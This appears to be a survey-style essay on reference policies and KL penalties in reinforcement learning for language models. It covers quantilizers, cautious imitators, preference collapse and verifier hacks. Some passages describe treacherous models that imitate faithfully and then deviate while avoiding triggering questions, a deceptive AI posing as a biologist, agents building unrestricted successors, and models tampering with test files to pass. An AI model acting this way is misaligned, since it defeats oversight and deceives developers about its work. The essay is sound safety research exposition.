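A policy that always did something the reference does once in 22,000 episodes would diverge from the reference by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat policy has diverged further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model of those people. Their guess is reasonable, but nobody counted such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

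The experiment also leaves out one step of the theory, because the theorem assumes that a policy is simple because it maximizes reward, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward is. The researchers did not vary the amount of training data or introduce an unprecedented event, which are the conditions the theorem is about. The results do show that a small budget can turn a good predictor toward simple behavior that its users would not want. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared this to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal.

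### Selecting from a simulated person

Imitation without any reward avoids much of this problem. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a very good imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and few would let everyone die if they did, so an imitator that did these things would be an obviously bad imitator. If a model gives a strange action a probability of one in a million, plain sampling produces it one time in a million, but an optimizer may search for it.

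If a quantilizer's reference is a model of a person, the factor of 1/q in its guarantee also multiplies the model's mistakes. Let e be the share of the model's actions that the person would never take. The quantilizer may take such actions with a probability of up to e/q, so e has to be much smaller than q for the guarantee to be useful. If q is 0.01 and the model makes such a mistake once in 1,000 actions, the limit is 10%. If it makes one in 100, the limit is 100%, which gives no protection.

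*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers how to build such a reference from a language model. Developers could tell the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task, and have it describe its plan. But the model might then write as someone who thinks he is good but isn't. Developers could instead ask it to imitate an extremely capable person, but a simulated biologist, for example, might invent something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

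Drawing many plans and keeping the best makes the simulated author less ordinary. The author might be the same biologist having the best insight of his life, a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Suppose one plan in 100,000 comes from such a simulated AI, and these plans rank at the very top because they are so clever. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would then choose one of them 1% of the time, even though no trusted biologist would have written it.

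One commenter suggested that developers ask only for fairly good research but keep adding the model's output to its training data, so that what it produces in response gradually improves. The post's author found this better than asking for superhuman work directly, but not very comforting, since there may be a continuous path from an average human to a dangerous model.

A quantilizer might also have little to choose from if the model predicts the person perfectly, because nearly all the probability could fall on a single plan. Suppose the model gives 97% to the person's usual plan, 1% to better plans and 2% to worse ones. A 0.1-quantilizer would still choose the usual plan 90% of the time. A smaller q would give more weight to the better plans, but it would also magnify any error in the 1% assigned to them. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the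 model's uncertainty and not from anything the person might do.

The model could produce useful variety by predicting what the person would do in different circumstances, such as after thinking of a random word or reading the same options in a different order. This treats many of the plans the person did not choose as ones that never came to mind. It works badly when the circumstances matter to the decision. For example, changing the temperature of the room is a poor way to generate advice on whether to wear a jacket.

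### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by using a different kind of imitator as the reference. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps many models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person for help.

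Suppose three models of a database engineer remain plausible and have equal weight.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the data without a copy | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| Make a copy, then delete | 90% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Leave the data alone | 10% | 14% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Ask the engineer | | | | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian predictor uses the average. A policy that always deleted the data without a copy would diverge from this predictor by log 50, or 3.9 nats, which a modest budget would allow, but it would diverge infinitely from the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues summarize the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

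The guarantee follows in one line. If the true model of the person is among the leading models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Every ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference's is then at least as large as the ratio to the person's, so

KL(π ‖ imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person).

Any policy that stays within a given budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the person. This is not true for an ordinary imitator, as the coin example showed.

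Given a number α, a model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For a starting weight of one in a million and 99% confidence, α must be below one in a hundred million. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, but it also lets in more models and leads to more questions.

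Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite lifetime. They illustrate this with an imaginary travel agency where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the employee. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

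The proven limit is far weaker than this result. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes in the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while asking at every step would give only 32,768.

### Why nobody can build it yet

The imitator needs a set of models that includes a correct model of the person, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic. Developers must also choose α without knowing the true model's starting weight. If models are programs and a faithful model of a person takes a million bits, that weight is 2 to the power of minus a million. A long initial period of demonstrations could raise it greatly, unless the rival models behave almost exactly like the true one during that period.

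An obvious way to approximate the cautious imitator is to train several neural networks and use the lowest of their probabilities, though networks with similar training may make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities. They therefore have no experiments with the cautious imitator as a reference.

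Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, raised a deeper objection in the comments on Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Some models might predict the person correctly for a long time and then, at a critical moment, predict something harmful. If each does this at a different moment, each question to the person rules out only one of them, so the number of questions could grow in proportion to the number of such models. Christiano thought their total weight might well exceed the true model's by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because a difference of 100 bits is tiny in a model of a trillion bits.

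Cohen replied that an honest model should be simpler than a treacherous one, which has to predict what the person would do and also decide when to deviate. He also expected many treacherous models to deviate at the same important moments, so that one question would expose them all. Christiano answered that the simplest way to predict correctly might be through some other program, and that a competent treacherous model would avoid deviating when disagreement was likely to trigger a question. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method that needs fewer questions but still depends on how much weight the harmful models have. Christiano added that efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, so running many could take far more computation.

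In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter respond to one of Christiano's scenarios, in which a predictor considers the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere produce its data so that they can later insert a harmful prediction. They argue that such beings would have to pick our world out of many they could exploit, and that a hypothesis that picks from the same worlds without any beings is simpler and explains the data equally well. This addresses one source of treacherous models, but there is still no way to measure how much weight a real neural network gives to such models.

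Even if the imitation were perfect, penalizing divergence from it would restrict what an agent can achieve, because it would exclude useful actions that no person would think of. One commenter in the online discussion argued that people can often judge results better than methods, and would happily reward a cure for malaria even if some steps toward it were unlike anything they would do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept a limitation of this kind, and describe their aim as decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

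### Later work on caution and asking for help

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a more practical method related to the cautious imitator. The method uses several generative models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives this output. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. After R failed attempts, it returns no answer.

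Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If two models give an output a probability of 0.1% and the third gives it 30%, the algorithm accepts that output about 1% of the time when it comes up. The algorithm always accepts an output if all three models give it the same probability. With s = 1, it uses the lowest probability, as the cautious imitator does. The algorithm doesn't need a correct model of a person, but it offers little protection if too few models are safe.

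Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) drop the KL penalty but keep the idea of asking for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, they prove that an agent can learn to perform nearly as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks when its situation is unlike any it has seen. This requires a way to measure how similar situations are, and lessons from one situation must carry over to similar ones. The total shortfall relative to the mentor grows with the number of steps T roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 530,000 after a million steps, so the guarantee takes a very long time to become useful in a complicated world.

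*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the open-mindedness behind the earlier theorem as a safeguard. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out that all later rewards will be −L, for the same reason that Solomonoff induction could not rule out a sudden change in the person. If this possibility lowers its expected reward to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

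Ebtekar and Cohen prove that for a large enough L, the agent's own optimizing policy never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles both the required L and their upper limit on how often the agent has to hand over control for safety. Protection against more complicated disasters may therefore require much more supervision. The agent still relies on an uncomputable predictor, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

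Ebtekar and Cohen mention two further problems. The agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor might be unable to stop it. The guarantee also assumes that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, even though each mentor has to take over in whatever situation the other policies have created.

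## What the reference policy endorses, including its flaws

Even a perfect imitation of a trusted person copies that person's mistakes and habits, and a KL penalty keeps a new policy close to them. The formula for the optimal policy shows how closely. It multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. For any two replies y₁ and y₂, the rescaling cancels out:

π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

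If the two replies earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference's ratio of their probabilities, whatever the size of β. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference's tendencies in anything the reward leaves out, which can include stereotypes, factual errors, style and missing warnings.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes short stories about surgeons. A good story earns a reward of 1 and a dull one earns 0, whether the surgeon is a man or a woman. In the reference policy's stories, 90% of the surgeons are men.

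| Story | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, about a man | 1 | 36% | 58.0% | 87.6% |
| Good, about a woman | 1 | 4% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Dull, about a man | 0 | 54% | 32.0% | 2.4% |
| Dull, about a woman | 0 | 6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| All stories about women | | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A weaker penalty produces more good stories, but women make up 10% of the surgeons in every column. To get equal numbers of men and women, the developers would have to give stories about women an extra reward of β · log 9, or about 2.2β.

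The overall share can also change when nobody rewards a change. Suppose instead that women appear in 5% of the reference's good stories and 20% of its dull ones, or 14% overall. At β = 0.25 nearly every story is good, and the share with women falls to 5.4%. The optimum keeps the reference's ratio only among stories with the same reward, so a trait that is more common in low-scoring stories becomes rarer overall.

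Replacing KL with chi-squared or a similar divergence doesn't help, because the factor that multiplies a reply's probability still depends only on the reply's reward. A quantilizer keeps the reference policy's probability ratios among actions above its cutoff, even when their rewards differ.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward, a rare correct solution stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was in the reference policy, however low developers set β. If rewards differ even slightly, a low β concentrates the optimum on one kind of answer. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

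GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the reward for good replies that are rare under the reference. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the reply is than a common good reply. At the optimum, all good replies are then equally likely. In experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality.

### What training does to the ratio

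Actual training may not even preserve the reference's ratio between equally rewarded replies. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a policy with 300 possible replies, including two groups of correct replies that earn the same reward. At each step, the policy draws 8 to 32 replies and learns from them. By chance, one group appears slightly more often, so training reinforces it more, and it then appears even more often.

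In 92.4% of 900 runs with a KL penalty (β of 0.01 or 0.05), at least one group became so rare within 1,000 steps that the policy drew it less than once per step on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered over the next 200 steps. The penalty's pull toward the reference's ratio was apparently too weak to reverse the drift.

Their remedy is to store varied correct solutions from the original model and train on them again, but only when the new policy has made them less likely. They tested it on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and six sets of math problems. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts was 44.2% before training, 45.4% after ordinary training and 46.9% after training with stored solutions. First-attempt accuracy was about the same for both kinds of training.

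A stronger KL penalty can also preserve variety, but its effect on how many problems the model solves depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared it with replaying solutions that the model had found during training. On the PantryPlan task, a penalty of β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty again gave more diversity, but the model solved only 21% of the problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% with replay. The initial policy was already very diverse on PantryPlan, which probably explains the good result there. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the penalty preserves useful variety if the base model is capable, but hinders learning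 if the base model rarely takes a valid step.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests penalizing a model only for changing the relative probabilities of correct answers. Unlike the usual penalty, this one doesn't penalize the model for learning to solve more of its problems. But since the automatic check determines which answers count as correct, this method also preserves the relative probabilities of wrong answers that pass.

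### Preference collapse

The reference policy can distort the result even when the reward represents human preferences exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where people disagree and a model should reflect how many hold each view. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the reward gap between two replies equals the log odds that people prefer one to the other.

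Suppose 60% of people would rather have a chatbot suggest coffee and 40% tea. The odds are 1.5, so the reward gap is log 1.5. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds by 1.5. If the reference suggests each drink equally often, the policy suggests coffee 60% of the time, as it should. If the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time, the policy does so 93% of the time. If the reference suggests coffee only 1% of the time, the policy does so 1.5% of the time, although most people prefer it.

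Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where a policy practically ignores a minority's preference. They argue that stopping training early can reduce the bias but cannot remove it, since the optimum is biased. A low β also causes collapse, even with an evenly balanced reference. A β of 0.1 raises the odds of suggesting coffee to 1.5¹⁰, so the policy suggests it 98% of the time.

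Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, the variety in the policy's outputs. The policy then maximizes the average of r(y) − log π(y), and its optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)). This matches the reward model's preferences exactly, but without a reference, the vast number of nonsensical texts becomes a problem. They therefore apply the entropy term only to replies that the reference gives at least a certain probability, and keep the usual KL term for the rest. The reference still determines which replies count as normal language, but no longer how often the policy should choose each one.

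The new method reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, measured on pairs of replies. At β = 1, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. At β = 0.1, it fell less for Llama, from 1.53 to 1.33, and the average reply grew from 131 to 256 tokens.

These numbers are weaker evidence about minority opinions than the name suggests. The reference's preferences between two random replies were mostly close to 0% or 100%. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is partly because the replies differ in length, since a longer text is usually far less probable. A model can also express the same opinion in many wordings. The weight it gives a minority view is the total probability of all of them, which comparing two particular wordings doesn't measure.

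### Biases that outlast post-training

Measurements of finished models suggest that many biases come from pretraining and survive later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 30 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. A clustering algorithm sorted the models by pretraining with two exceptions.

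*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined the inner workings of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Stereotypes depended on nearly the same layers and token positions before and after post-training. Post-training changed the strength of the stereotypes modestly, by amounts that varied with the model and the type of bias. Gender stereotypes were the strongest before and after, followed by those about professions and race. Comparisons like these cannot show how much of the persistence is due to a KL penalty, since biases can also survive because training never targeted them.

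The reward is not an independent check on the reference either, because both can inherit the same bias from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's family of open models, differ systematically in the values they favor. The researchers traced these differences to the pretrained models, and found that they remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same data. The reward can therefore strengthen a bias already in the reference. If the reference favors a view by nine to one and the reward adds an advantage of only 0.5β, the view's share rises from 90% to 94%.

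Post-training can also introduce bias that the pretrained model lacked. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested language models as substitutes for human annotators. The pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average error of 0.009, compared with 0.098 for its post-trained version. For the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, the figures were 0.017 and 0.092. The post-trained models' answers also varied much less. However, a larger pretrained Gemma gave usable responses to only 19 of 120 items, probably because it had trouble following the required format.

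### Hacks that the reference already contains

An automatic check gives the same reward to a correct program and to a wrong one that passes its tests. Suppose that 24% of a reference model's programs are correct, 6% are wrong but pass, and 70% fail. Under a very weak KL penalty, about 80% of the optimal policy's programs are correct and about 20% are wrong but pass. Wrong programs still make up one fifth of those that pass, but users receive more than three times as many of them. A penalty strong enough to keep the wrong programs near 6% would also keep the correct ones near 24%.

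Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call these passing errors hacks and examine what a KL penalty can guarantee about them. They assume that training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient. The policy's divergence from the reference then never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial pass rate, and Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on how much the hack rate can change. With p = 0.3 and β = 10, the divergence is at most 0.07 nats, so the hack rate can change by at most 19 percentage points. At β = 0.05, a more usual setting, the divergence can be as high as 14 nats, and the bound no longer rules out any hack rate. Since the bound applies to the change from the reference's own hack rate, the penalty guarantees few hacks only if the reference produces few and the policy stays close to it.

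Moya and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. If we divide the passing programs into groups A and B, one hypothesis is that A is correct and B is wrong, and another is the reverse. Both hypotheses fit every test result, so training produces the same data and the same updates under both. An update that makes B rarer therefore reduces hacks under the first hypothesis but reduces correct answers under the second. The argument still holds with a KL penalty that uses a fixed reference, because the penalty doesn't depend on which programs are correct.

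The result concerns the worst case, and Moya and colleagues accept that a penalty may work well on particular tasks. If developers have good reason to believe their reference policy rarely cheats, they know more than the theorem assumes.

Pulling a policy back toward its reference can even increase errors. Suppose a check accepts every reply, and a policy answers correctly 80% of the time while its reference does so 60% of the time. Every reply gets the same reward, so only the penalty affects training, and it pulls the policy back toward 60%. Moya and colleagues give such an example for a penalty on changes in the ratio between two replies, and a KL penalty has the same effect.

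Without a penalty, real training can increase the hacks' share of passing replies, because all replies depend on the same network parameters. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that changes that favor correct replies over failing ones may also favor hacks over correct replies, though sometimes they do the opposite. The second never lowers the hacks' share and gets stronger as that share grows. A starting model that already cheats is therefore at greater risk of learning to cheat more.

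*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how few examples of cheating it can take to teach a model to cheat. In its number puzzle, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file, so it can cheat by making the test accept anything. The researchers generated example solutions with OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, as is common practice. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were cheats.

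Only two of eight open models learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the examples before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not cheated before, passed the test by cheating in 96.3% of its final evaluation. It always tampered with the test file, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat by itself changed the puzzle's target. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

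Preserved ratios can explain part of this growth, because they apply to each problem separately. If a model solves an easy puzzle in 60% of attempts and cheats in 1%, cheats make up 1.6% of its passing replies. If it solves a hard puzzle in only 0.1% of attempts and still cheats in 1%, cheats make up 91%. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. But some of their models also gave up correct methods they had already learned, which preserved ratios do not explain. The training settings in the paper list no KL coefficient, so the results are evidence about the starting model, not the penalty.

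Removing the cheats from the examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy in the comparison. Removing them requires someone to verify the examples once. Moya and colleagues instead have auditors check some of the accepted answers during training, and use the results to make errors less likely. Their proof assumes the audits cover every error the policy produces, but partial audits also reduced errors and increased correct answers in their experiments.

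### Choosing a reference

These findings matter when developers choose which model to freeze as the reference. A raw pretrained model has the widest range of behavior and has not learned any hacks from rewards, but it often fails to behave like an assistant. If it follows an instruction in 2% of attempts, a policy that always follows that instruction already diverges from the model by 3.9 nats before getting any better at the task itself.

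The reference policy is usually a fine-tuned model, which keeps the trained policy in a region where, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, language quality is known to be reasonable. But fine-tuning can reduce the penalty for a hack. If a fine-tuned model cheats in 1.2% of its answers, a policy that always cheats incurs a divergence of only 4.4 nats. If the pretrained model cheated only once in a million answers, using it as the reference would roughly triple that divergence.

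Using a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning as the reference policy lets the model keep the skills it learned there without being penalized for them again. It also makes earlier reward hacks part of the default behavior, as with the goblins in OpenAI's models.

Developers can combine reference policies. He and colleagues note a trade-off between the penalty toward the fine-tuned model and the limit on each update. If both constraints are KL penalties of equal strength, the optimal policy is the geometric mean of the two reference policies, reweighted by reward. Suppose one model makes 90% of its surgeons men and the other 70%. If the reward is the same for men and women, the combined policy makes about 82% of them men, so combining the references reduces the first model's bias but doesn't remove it.

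### Resetting the reference during training

Some developers replace the reference during a run with a copy of the current policy, a technique called a reference reset. In the ideal case, each round of training multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β). After k rounds, the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β),

which is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues give this derivation. It implies that the resets never change the ratio between two replies with equal reward, but they steadily weaken the limit on everything else.

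In the three-reply example, the default drifts if the reference is reset to the current policy after each round. With β = 5, the share of confident nonsense rises from 1% to 2.5%, 6.1%, 14.1%, 28.9% and then 49.9%. Each round moves the policy only modestly from that round's reference, but after five rounds the policy is the same as after one run at β = 1.

In experiments, however, resets did better than this calculation suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The table shows how often the larger reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

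| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Five rounds of resets at β = 0.3 should reach the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.06. After five rounds, the proxy rewards were about the same, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets. Reducing β in stages while keeping the original reference also helped, but less.

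Ackermann and colleagues think the reason is that long rounds give the policy time to settle in the broad regions of high reward that their gradient regularization also favors, and that the next penalty then holds it there. On more open-ended instructions, resets beat a fixed reference by half a percentage point for the smallest model, but trailed it by half a point for the middle one and 3.6 points for the largest. Resets also take many more training steps.

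He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, reset the reference for image generators. One of their examples is a reward for legible text, which a model can earn by producing noisy images with blurry backgrounds. They object that a fixed reference keeps an unusual image rare even when it is equally good. Resets alone don't solve this, because two equally rewarded images keep the same relative probability through every ideal round of training. GARDO therefore also raises the reward of good images that differ from the others. It applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of images, those that the proxy scores much higher than two other reward models do. Developers who reset the reference this way rely on those other reward models to detect when the new reference has become worse.

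### Is ordinary behavior a reasonable default?

The best argument for the reference policy is that it fills in what a reward leaves out. A reward for working software doesn't cover variable names, politeness or whether to email strangers, and no designer could list all such matters. A model of ordinary behavior contains many conventions that people follow without writing them down. Amodei and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting the current state of the world to reflect what people want. Ordinary mistakes are also easier to handle, because people know them and have ways of catching them, such as code review.

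Some evidence suggests that the default is decent. Six of the eight models in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment did not cheat until they had learned from contaminated examples, even though cheating would have earned full reward. The pretrained models in *From Fallback to Frontline* were less biased than the ones developers had deliberately improved.

Critics of the default object that raters do not necessarily approve of whatever the reward leaves unspecified. Raters who ignore whether a surgeon is a man or a woman, for example, have not endorsed a ratio of nine to one. How often a behavior appears in text is also a poor measure of how common it is in life, let alone how good it is. People write a lot about crimes and little about uneventful days, and some groups write far more than others. Xiao and colleagues add that a restaurant chain asking a model whether customers would prefer a vegan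 dish or a spicy meat dish needs the actual proportions, which the reference may distort. Because one model can write for millions of people, it can also repeat a skewed ratio more widely than any single author could.

The penalty also discourages improvements as much as equally large changes for the worse. If a society's views on some question have changed since the training text was written, it would want the model to depart from the reference policy, but only the reward can offset the penalty for doing so.

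But the alternatives also need a default. GX-Chen and colleagues make all good solutions equally likely, but the result depends on how one counts solutions, since an idea with two wordings would get twice the probability of an idea with one. Xiao and colleagues propose matching human preferences, which suits a choice between coffee and tea but works poorly for factual questions, because if 30% of people preferred a false answer, the model would give it 30% of the time.

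The objection is strongest for flaws that developers already know about, and those are the easiest to correct. Moving the surgeons from nine men in ten to an equal split adds only about 0.5 nats of KL divergence, and training can make that change if the reward favors it. The penalty does nothing to remove flaws that nobody has noticed, as critics say, but they have no alternative default that is known to contain fewer.
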